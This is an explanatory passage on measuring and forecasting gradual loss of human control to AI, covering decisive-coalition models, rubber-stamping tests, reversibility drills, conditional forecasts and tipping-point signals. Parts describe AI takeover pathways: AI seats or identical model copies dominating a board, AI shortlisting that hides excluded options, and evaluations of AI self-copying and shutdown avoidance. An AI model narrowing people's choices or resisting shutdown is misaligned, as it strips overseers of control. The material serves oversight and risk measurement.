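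Listeners would be a poor source of this information. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), which covered 9,000 people in eight countries, reports that 74% of streaming users did not think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists, whereas Deezer's own data suggest that 57% of people do. The two figures may describe different groups, but if they described the same one, at least 31% of people would have AI music in their playlists without realizing it.

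The complexity of law is a proxy for whether people can still understand the rules they live under. Legal scholars were counting the words and cross-references in statutes long before chatbots, so a baseline exists for some countries. But laws had already been growing longer for decades, so a further rise would not by itself show that AI was the cause. The proxy could also miss a real loss of understanding, because a short statute that lets an automated agency settle all the details would look simple even if citizens had no idea how the agency reached its decisions.

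*Tracking AI Influence* is a public website meant to gather indicators of this kind in one place. This is useful, but most of the indicators still measure how present AI is rather than whether humans have lost control.

### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux try to measure control more directly, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

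Suppose a board has five seats and decides by majority vote. Any three members can settle a vote, so the board has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three members from five. The table shows how the makeup of these coalitions changes as AI systems replace people.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
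| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, nine of the ten minimal coalitions include an AI, and all ten include a human. With three, one coalition consists only of AIs, and people can no longer settle anything without an AI's vote. The number of all-human coalitions would be a better leading indicator here than the number of all-AI coalitions, because it falls from 10 to 4 with the first AI seat, while the number of all-AI coalitions stays at zero until people have lost their majority.

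Moon and Boudreaux call giving seats to AI "AI enfranchisement", one of three ways people can lose influence. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the board shrinks from five people to three, its minimal coalitions are still all human, but each needs two members instead of three. A monitor would miss this change by tracking only the coalitions' composition, and would miss every change in the table by tracking only their size.

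The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options people choose from. Suppose the five-person board appoints a chief executive from a shortlist of three, which an AI has picked from 200 applicants. All ten minimal coalitions appear to contain only people, yet no group of board members can appoint any of the other 197 applicants. Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) calls this the subtlest pathway because people would not know what the AI had excluded. To record it, a monitor has to treat the shortlisting as part of the decision, so that the AI belongs to every coalition that could appoint one of the excluded applicants.

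In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A board can reach this state sooner than the number of seats suggests. If its AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, they are effectively one member with several votes. Two copies need the support of any one human to win. Three copies win every vote alone, and no group can win without them, so the board has reached the end state with two people still on it. Anyone who monitors coalitions should therefore check which systems share a supplier or an underlying model.

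Such a state might be irreversible because people would have lost skills, going back would be costly, and, as Boudreaux points out, the AI systems would have to agree to hand back power. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

Few real decisions have rules as clear as a board's voting rules. In a hospital or ministry, the monitor would have to work out who can approve, block or delay each type of decision, and two monitors might reach different answers. The model also assumes that every vote is a free choice, so a board whose five human members always accept an AI's recommendation still has ten all-human coalitions and a perfect score.

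### Heavy use without loss of control

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many proposed metrics do not distinguish between uses of AI that empower people and uses that disempower them. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may simply be getting more done. A small charity that could never afford a programmer gains influence when AI builds its website, but an adoption index would count this as increased dependence.

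This objection is largely right about adoption figures. In Sharma and colleagues' results, for example, software development was the most common use of Claude but carried very little disempowerment potential. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say it is an open question how to tell when AI helpfully augments people and when it harmfully displaces them. Boudreaux says his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations.

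But individual gains can coexist with a collective loss. A thousand firms may each gain by letting AI set their prices, while customers and regulators no longer have a person to complain to. Boudreaux's model concerns this collective kind of influence.

The LessWrong post suggests several ways to supplement adoption figures, including interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. Interviews can reveal details that adoption figures don't capture, such as whether a designer uses AI to carry out an idea or just picks the best of ten images, which the post describes as closer to curation than to making art. The post also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, but the evidence from chatbot ratings and playlists suggests that many would not know if they were. Questions about specific events should work better than questions about feelings. An interviewer could ask when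 someone last rejected a recommendation, how they noticed the problem and what their manager did about it.

Another suggestion is to test whether people can predict what a system will do. The post gives the example of a remote control for the universe. If its buttons are unlabelled, its owner has enormous power in theory but very little in practice. For example, a monitor could show loan officers a set of applications, ask them to predict the AI's decisions, and track how often they are right.

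### Tests for rubber-stamping

The post's most practical proposal is to check whether people are "rubber-stamping" AI decisions (approving them without real scrutiny). Researchers have studied a closely related problem, overreliance, for decades. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on AI beyond what its abilities warrant, and reviews the usual measures.

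The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. It cannot separate people who defer to the AI from people who would have reached the same answer alone. To deal with this, researchers ask for an answer before and after showing the AI's advice. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their answer to match the AI. For numerical estimates, they use the weight of advice:

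weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer).

If a surveyor values a house at £200,000, the AI's estimate is £300,000 and the surveyor settles on £275,000, the weight is 75,000 / 100,000 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the surveyor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it entirely.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these measures do not work for chatbots. A long exchange may have no first answer or single recommendation, and users may accept one part of a reply and reject another. They suggest comparing a user's draft with the final text and tracking how much the user adopts from one turn to the next. These alternatives measure how much people rely on AI but not whether they should.

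Employers can more easily measure the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that people reject. Boudreaux lists it among his warning signs, along with how much time people have for decisions and how wide the AI's authority is. A falling rate is ambiguous, because the AI may be making fewer mistakes. Even a stable rate can mislead. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 40 of them wrong, and two reviewers each reject 40. If the first rejects 36 of the wrong recommendations and the second rejects only 4, both have an override rate of 4%, but the first catches 90% of the errors and the second catches 10%.

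Review time is easy to record and useful for identifying the most cursory reviews. If a case file takes at least two minutes to read and the typical approval takes 15 seconds, most reviewers are not reading the files. A longer review time is much weaker evidence that a reviewer read the file, since the file can be left open while the reviewer does something else.

Planted errors give the clearest evidence, because the tester knows which recommendations are wrong. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% takes about 80 planted errors in each period, by the formula used for colonoscopies. Fewer than two a week would therefore be enough to compare a whole team's catch rate, though not each reviewer's, from one year to the next.

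The tester has to intercept every planted error before it harms anyone, and the errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes. Realistic errors become harder to create as AI improves, because its remaining mistakes are more convincing and people may not know what they look like. Planting errors also makes them more common. A reviewer who normally sees one error in 1,000 files will probably be more alert after seeing one in 100, so the test may overstate how well people normally perform.

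A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that such tests focus on failures that are easy to define and miss the institution's incentives. A reviewer may notice an error and keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it to a manager who takes months to respond. Testers could partly account for this by tracking each planted error until someone corrects it. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors but the organisation corrects only half of those in time, the effective detection rate is 40%.

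### Reversibility drills

Reviewers who catch an AI system's errors might still be unable to take over from it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for deliberation. An organisation could test this with a drill in which it makes one type of decision without AI for a limited time.

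Unlike a withdrawal test, a drill also shows whether an office has enough capable people, whether they can read the records, and whether anyone still has the authority to decide. An office might fail the drill even if every official in it passes a withdrawal test.

Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a day with AI, and 20 officials check the results. In a drill, each official decides 15 claims a day by hand, so the office completes 300 and falls behind by 700 a day. To keep up without AI, it would need 67 officials. If recruiting and training the other 47 took six months, or about 125 working days, the backlog would reach about 87,500 claims before it stopped growing.

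The six months is an estimate of A, the response time in L + A < N. Without the drill, planners would have to guess it. Repeating the drill each year would show whether A is growing. If officials decide 15 claims a day in the first year and 12 in the third, the office needs 84 officials instead of 67, even though its daily work hasn't changed. Testers should also check the quality of the decisions, because officials under pressure could maintain their daily totals by approving every claim.

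Drills answer the LessWrong objection better than adoption figures do, because they test whether people could change course if they wanted to. An office that uses AI for everything can still change course if it passes its drill. If it fails, it has become dependent, though that may still be a sensible choice for low-stakes work. However, a drill cannot detect agenda control, because officials may decide every claim by hand and never learn about applicants an AI turned away earlier.

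Passing a drill is also weaker evidence about a whole society than about one office. During a drill, everyone else's AI is still running, and the office can borrow staff or ask another department for help. If hundreds of offices had to return to human decisions in the same month, they would all try to recruit the same few people.

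## Forecasting long-run outcomes from short-run indicators

No drill can show whether a whole society could take its decisions back from AI, and the answer may not be clear for decades. Until then, people have to judge how likely that is. Forecasters can make their judgement easier to examine by naming events in the next few years that would change their minds. They can also consider harms that have never happened, because they set their own weights rather than deriving them from past data, as the surrogate index does.

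### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if some other event happens. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that by 2060 a country will be unable to collect its taxes without AI. The forecaster also sees a 20% chance of an indicator event, which is that fewer than half of newly qualified accountants pass an exam without AI in 2030. The forecaster will raise the chance of the outcome to 30% if the indicator event happens and lower it to 5% if it doesn't.

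These figures have to fit together:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

Someone who expects to be more worried in 2030, on average, should already be more worried today. The same rule limits how much a likely event can raise a forecast. If an outcome now has a 10% chance, an event with a 50% chance of happening could raise that to 20% at most.

The forecasting website Metaculus publishes questions like these as "conditional pairs", with one question for each way the event could turn out. Forecasters can be scored on only one of the two, because the other's condition is never met.

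Like other proxies, an indicator event need not cause the outcome, so preventing it may not make the country any safer.

### The value of an indicator

A good indicator is one that forecasters expect to remove much of their uncertainty. For an outcome with probability p, one measure of uncertainty is the variance, p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. In the tax example, the variance today is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It will be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if the event happens and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 if it doesn't. The expected variance is therefore

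0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.08.

The indicator is expected to reduce the variance by 0.01, or 11%. If the exam results are bad, the forecaster will be less certain than before, since 30% is closer to 50% than 10% is. All of the expected reduction comes from the more likely case, in which the results are good.

A shortcut gives the same answer. If q is the chance of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of the outcome with and without it, the expected reduction is

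q × (1 − q) × (p₁ − p₀)² = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.01.

The table compares this indicator with three others for an outcome that has a 10% chance.

| Indicator event | Chance of event | Chance of outcome if it happens | Chance of outcome if not | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor exam results, as above | 20% | 30% | 5% | 11% |
| Rare but very alarming | 1% | 80% | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| Even odds, strong link | 50% | 18% | 2% | 7% |
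| Even odds, weak link | 50% | 12% | 8% | 0.4% |

The rare event would be the most frightening news, but it will probably not happen, and the forecaster would learn very little from its absence. The measure also ignores timing, so an event in 2050 can score as well as one in 2030, although it leaves twenty fewer years for a response.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a way of finding such indicators. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-run questions, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then named events that would change it substantially and that had at least a 10%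 chance of happening. They usually traced a path of increasingly strong warning signs, for example in 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result is a tree that branches on whether each event happens, with a new probability of extinction for each branch.

Interviewees usually described events loosely, such as "major progress" in some field. Question writers turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters who doubted that AI would cause extinction spent about a minute forecasting each question. The researchers used these forecasts, and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each answered a random selection.

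McCaslin and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, a logarithmic alternative to variance, and ranked questions by the percentage of entropy each was expected to remove. The two measures agree fairly well in the tax example, where entropy gives 14% and variance gives 11%, but they can differ greatly when the outcome is very unlikely. One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of a particular warning event at 0.5%, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if the event happened. Asking whether the event will happen removes 25% of this person's entropy but only about 5% of the variance.

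That event, which the researchers call an "administrative disempowerment warning shot", was the top-ranked indicator for 2030 in both groups, and it closely resembles the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. It would occur if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze the assets of at least 1% of its population for over a year. On average, it removed 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty and 1.3% of the experts'. But the superforecasters' average depends heavily on the one person described above, and for the other seven it was only about 0.5%.

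The experts expected to learn much more from later events. On average, they expected the answer to a question for 2030 to remove 0.6% of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for a question set between 2040 and 2070. The most informative question, at 14.7%, was whether by 2070 the world would still lack a highly capable AI system that experts considered safely aligned with human goals. The most informative evidence may therefore arrive too late to use. The superforecasters saw little difference between early and late questions.

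Several indicators together can be more informative than one. Seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four warning events. Their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, which would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Among questions for 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The comparison favoured the new method, because the same superforecasters had helped to choose the shortlist, whereas the researchers chose the website questions mainly by popularity, and few people write such questions to serve as indicators. The samples were also too small to show that any one shortlisted question was better than another. The study is therefore stronger evidence that asking experts for indicators can work than that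 these indicators are the right ones.

### Whether early evidence settles disagreements

If two people disagree about a distant outcome, a good indicator might show within a few years who is closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for signs of agreement in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, debated them in teams and earned rewards for persuasive arguments. After months of forecasting and debate, the median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

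A second Institute project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 22 people with opposing views for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close the 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point.

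An indicator can change the forecasts of both sides and still leave most of their disagreement in place, whichever way it turns out. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and would move to 25% if a warning event happened and 15% if it didn't. A sceptic starts at 1%, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap between them is now 19 points, and would be 19.5 points after the event or 14.5 points without it.

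The Institute concluded that the groups disagreed more about the long run, and about how much evidence an unprecedented claim requires, than about the next few years. Their forecasts were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The worried group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Many of the sceptics apparently had more doubt about how soon the harm would come than about whether it was possible.

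Later results have not settled the matter either. In 2025, the Institute checked the tournament's near-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, an outcome the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. That result alone favours the experts by almost four to one. But across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had little relation to how worried they were about extinction. In the conditional trees study, two of the seven superforecasters in the final survey had roughly quadrupled their estimates since the previous year, one from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five had not changed theirs.

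The Effective Altruism Forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests keeping the structure of another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities. This may at least show where the two people disagree. For example, they might agree about how quickly accountants will lose their skills but disagree about whether a country could retrain them. They could then look for evidence about retraining.

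### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check in time

Forecasters usually improve by finding out how wrong they were. A common measure of this error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Forecasters who expect to be scored have a reason to report what they really believe.

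Scoring forecasts against what happens doesn't work for an outcome in 2100. Most of today's forecasters will be dead by then, and if humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A single result would also be weak evidence. If humanity survives, the sceptics, who put the risk at 0.12%, will have done better than the worried group, who put it at 20%, but survival is only about 1.25 times as likely on the sceptics' view. People could still be around to score a forecast about lost human influence, but they would first have to agree on whether the loss had happened.

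One remedy is to score the near-term questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* notes that forecasts become less accurate over longer horizons. It describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of short-run questions that give early signs of which imagined future is emerging. In the tax example, the exam results in 2030 would show whether 20% was a reasonable forecast for that event, but not whether 30% was the right figure for what follows. Forecasters therefore get feedback only on their short-run forecasts, and the tournament results suggest that skill at these may reveal little about skill at long-run ones.

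Researchers can also check whether forecasters update as they said they would. If the accountants do badly in 2030 and the forecaster raises the chance of the outcome to only 12%, the earlier figure of 30% did not accurately predict their response. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a check of this kind once their own questions start to be answered in 2030. The public can also make forecasts on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which includes the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators, and stays open until July 2100.

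The other main remedy, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting another expert group's estimate. If that group is well informed and trying to find the right answer, forecasters can usually predict its estimate best by looking for the right answer themselves. In a 2021 experiment on questions with known answers, Ezra Karger and colleagues found that reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring and more accurate than those made without scoring. The Institute used the method in its tournament.

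Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement even when everyone is wrong. Suppose a forecaster has good private reasons to believe the chance of an outcome is 5%, but expects the other group to say 1%. The forecaster will get the best score by saying 1%. Researchers can ask for both the forecaster's own belief and a prediction of the other group's, but they can score only the prediction. The problem is worst for harms that few people have noticed, because those people lose points for reporting what they believe.

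### Expert estimates of the loss of human agency

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to quantify AI risks. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's estimates and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study consulted 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. One of its 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. This could leave people feeling disempowered, unable to shape their own lives or "cognitively enfeebled".

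The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Assuming governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions, they put every risk at 5% or higher and only five above 10%. Loss of human agency was not among those five, so its estimate lies between 5% and 10%. They put power centralization, which is also part of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, at 11%, or 18% without new precautions.

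A 5 to 10% chance of catastrophe within five years sounds very high for a harm that is supposed to be slow. The definition of catastrophe partly explains the figure. The wording on MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* includes more than a million deaths, global democratic collapse and a financial loss of $100 billion or more, which is only about 0.1% of the world's yearly economic output. None of the scale's ten types of harm is a loss of skill or of the ability to decide, so experts had to translate lost agency into something else, such as lost rights or money, and they may not all have chosen the same thing.

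The way the experts answered may also have raised the figures. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and people given a fixed set of options tend to assign some points to each. This could help explain why even exposure to toxic content received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The published figures are also averages, which a few very worried people can raise considerably. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 60%, the average is 6.9%.

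Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and they rated only the risks they said they knew about. Such people may be more worried than other experts. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more, but Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks this way because the outcomes are probably correlated and they never asked the experts for a combined figure.

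Other surveys of AI experts show how much question wording can matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses one in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap is reasonable because employers need time to adopt new technology, but 69 years is a long time for adoption. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a survey the year before. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few forecasts with known results to tell how well calibrated its methods are.

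The Delphi figures are therefore more useful for comparing risks than for estimating any one risk's likelihood, and even the comparisons are uncertain. Overreliance on AI, the category closest to deskilling, ranked 20th of 24 for severity but eighth when all the experts named their three biggest concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not capture everything the experts care about, and acknowledge that people may find it easier to imagine security disasters than gradual social change at each level of the scale. Researchers could ask a future panel about 2050 instead of 2030 and define the harm directly, for example as most hospitals being unable to treat patients safely for a month without AI.

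## Deciding when a reading justifies action

A government that has forecasts and indicators still has to decide how bad a reading must be before it acts. If it knows the probabilities, weighing the harm from delay against the harm from false alarms is fairly simple arithmetic. Much of the dispute over AI policy is about what to do when nobody knows the probabilities.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a tax ministry could hand all its assessments to an AI system and close the college that trains its inspectors. Once the teachers have gone, it cannot reopen the college at acceptable cost. In billions of pounds, the switch would save 1 over the next few years and 5 after that. But there is a 20% chance that the system will one day fail in a way that only trained inspectors could put right, at a cost of 20. The expected value of switching now is

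1 + 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 2.

Never switching is worth 0, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour the switch.

The ministry could instead keep the college open, try the system in one region and decide in a few years, giving up the early saving of 1. If the trial shows for certain whether the system is dangerous, the ministry will switch in the 80% of cases where the system is safe and otherwise stay as it is. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, twice as much as switching now. If the trial gives no information about the danger, the ministry faces the same gamble later without the early saving, and waiting is worth only 5 − 4 = 1.

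The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and from the economist Claude Henry, who published it separately the same year. They showed that the chance to learn is a reason to hold back from an irreversible project, such as building on wild land, even for someone who is not averse to risk. Economists call the benefit quasi-option value and measure it in two ways. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares waiting and learning with waiting without learning, which gives 4 − 1 = 3 for the ministry. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* compares waiting and learning with the best immediate commitment, which gives 4 − 2 = 2. The ministry needs the OECD's figure because it includes the saving the ministry gives up by waiting.

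There are few empirical estimates of quasi-option value. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified protecting more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

Waiting here means holding off on the irreversible step. If the ministry studies the question while its offices adopt the system and the college loses its teachers, the ministry will no longer have a choice when the results arrive. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change, where postponing emission cuts avoids spending that nobody can recover but lets the planet keep warming.

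### How good the indicator has to be

No trial will give the ministry certainty. Suppose it tests the inspectors in the trial region without AI, and treats an average score below a set level as an alarm. The test gives an alarm in 80% of the cases where the switch is dangerous, and a false alarm in 20% of the cases where it is safe. If the ministry switches only when there is no alarm, waiting is worth

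0.8 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 15 = 2.6.

The 15 is the loss of 20 minus the later saving of 5. Waiting for this indicator is better than switching now, but only by 0.6. If an indicator catches a share s of dangerous cases and has a false alarm rate f, waiting is worth 1 + 3s − 4f. With 20% false alarms, the indicator has to catch more than 60% of dangerous cases for waiting to be better than switching now.

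The ministry can use odds to work out how likely danger is after an alarm. A 20% chance of danger is odds of 1 to 4. An alarm is four times as likely when the switch is dangerous as when it is safe (80% against 20%), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by four. The first raises them to 4 to 4, a 50% chance, and the second raises them to 16 to 4, an 80% chance.

The ministry should refuse to switch whenever the probability of danger is above 25%, because at 25% the expected loss (0.25 × 20) equals the later saving of 5. One alarm is therefore enough to stop the switch, even though it has a 50% chance of being false. This standard of evidence is lower than a criminal court's because a mistaken switch loses a net 15, compared with 5 for a mistaken refusal.

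People who agree about the indicator can still disagree about the response. An official who initially put the risk at 1% would raise that to about 4% after one alarm and 14% after two, and would still want to switch.

The next step is to choose the pass mark below which the test raises an alarm. A higher pass mark catches more dangerous cases but causes more false alarms. The table shows hypothetical figures for five pass marks on the same test.

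| False alarms | Dangerous cases caught | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after no alarm | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 37% | 3% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 6% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 66% | 62% | 9% | 2.6 |
| 5% | 52% | 72% | 11% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 26% | 87% | 16% | 1.7 |

The strictest standard of proof, a 1% false-alarm rate, does worst. The ministry can be fairly sure that an alarm is real, but it misses about three-quarters of the dangerous cases and would have done better by switching straight away. The 5% limit that scientists often use has no special merit here. The best level depends on the costs. If the loss were 40 instead of 20, accepting 40% false alarms would be about as good as accepting 20%, and both would be far better than the stricter levels.

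False alarms can also do harm that this calculation doesn't include. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a review of warnings for tipping points, mentions expensive measures that turn out to be unnecessary and a loss of credibility for the whole warning system. It also considers precautions that cost nothing and can only help, which nobody needs a warning to take.

### Combining alarms

A second indicator does not always improve the decision. Suppose the ministry adds an independent one that is just as accurate. If it refuses to switch when either gives an alarm, it will catch 96% of dangerous cases but have false alarms in 36% of safe ones, and waiting is worth 2.4, less than with one indicator. If it refuses only when both give an alarm, waiting is worth about 2.8. One alarm and one clear result cancel out, leaving the probability of danger at 20%, which is low enough to switch.

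Related indicators add less evidence than independent ones, as with the proxies that all depended on one flawed survey. Suppose that half the time the second indicator repeats the first, perhaps because both use the same exam, and the rest of the time it is independent. After the first alarm, the second indicator has a 90% chance of agreeing if the switch is dangerous and a 60% chance if it is safe. Its alarm multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 60%. A fully independent indicator would raise it to 80%.

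### Tipping points and critical slowing down

Some systems change little for years and then shift abruptly when they pass a tipping point, much like the threshold pattern that Šucha describes. Ecologists and climate scientists have tried to find a warning that works even when nobody knows where the tipping point is. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* explains that as a system approaches one of a broad class of tipping points, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. Similarly, a marble rolls back to the bottom of a steep bowl quickly but takes much longer in a nearly flat one.

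Suppose a bad software update pushes the inspectors' scores below normal, and the gap then closes at a recovery rate r. After one year, a fraction e^(−r) of the gap remains. If random disturbances keep arriving, this fraction is also the lag-one autocorrelation, meaning the autocorrelation φ from one year to the next:

φ = e^(−r).

When the recovery rate r falls from 0.5 to 0.1, φ rises from 0.61 to 0.90, and the time to recover halfway lengthens from 1.4 years to almost 7. According to *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, so it would become five times as large.

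An analyst would need a very long record to detect the rise in autocorrelation. By the usual approximation for the error in such estimates, the analyst would need about 70 yearly readings at each level to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.61 from 0.90. Monthly readings would only shorten the 70 years to about 60, because consecutive months are so similar in a system that recovers slowly.

Timing the recovery directly would be quicker. *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming* includes a population model in which researchers caused seven disturbances at each temperature and averaged the recovery rates. Scientists can rarely disturb a real lake or climate repeatedly, but the ministry could time how long its offices take to return to normal after each outage or drill.

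The method has had some success. In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008), Vasilis Dakos and colleagues found slowing before eight ancient climate shifts. Another team reported a related sign, flickering between two states, before a lake became overloaded with nutrients. But scientists often test these signals on records they already know end in a collapse. Such tests can show how often the signals catch a real transition, but not how often they give a false alarm.

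Critical slowing down has also clearly failed as a warning sign in some cases. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the method gave no usable warning before honey bee colonies collapsed. Other researchers have found that the signals falsely predict abrupt losses of sea ice and are of limited use with data from real lakes.

Slowing recovery does not always give warning of a tipping point. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) uses three simple systems to show that slowing may become visible only very close to the tipping point. Analysts may also watch the wrong variable. *Time scale of resilience loss* gives the example of salinity, which has little to do with an algal bloom and so would not warn of one. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) points out that systems that naturally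 cycle or behave chaotically may show no slowing, although it still considers the method a strong basis for warnings in a wide range of natural systems. A large random shock can also tip a system that is still recovering quickly.

The records for human societies are usually too short. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* looked for warnings in archaeological data on more than 2,500 dwellings in the US Southwest, but the record contains only a limited number of periods. Most professions have even less data on what their members can do without AI. Finding no slowing in a profession would therefore be very weak evidence that it is safe.

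### A simulated tipping point for human skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, predict a tipping point in people's reliance on AI. Their model follows human capability H and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The α term represents learning. People learn by practising the tasks they have not delegated, and learn faster if they already have some skill. The β term represents forgetting, which grows with delegation. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people who have lost all their skill relearn it slowly. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when others are delegating.

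Park and colleagues ran a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, 50 times for each of 50 values of K. Average capability stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80. It was 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90 and under 0.05 when K was 0.95. Capability fell most steeply when K was about 0.85, and this threshold moved between 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the assumptions.

The threshold of 0.85 comes from a simulation, and nobody has measured it. Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis and say that current evidence supports the model's rates of forgetting but not the existence of a threshold. Even the rates are weakly supported. Park and colleagues fitted the rate for each of four fields to a single observation, and one of those four observations was the disputed Polish colonoscopy result. They also treated a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of skill. The model closely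 fits PISA mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, but those scores declined gradually, so the fit is not evidence of a threshold.

It is also unclear how to measure K. Park and colleagues divide AI systems' scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by the scores of human experts. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. They describe these figures as upper bounds because such tests may overstate real competence. An exam ratio of 0.86 may not correspond to a K of 0.86 in the equations. If it did, it would have set off an alarm more than three years ago.

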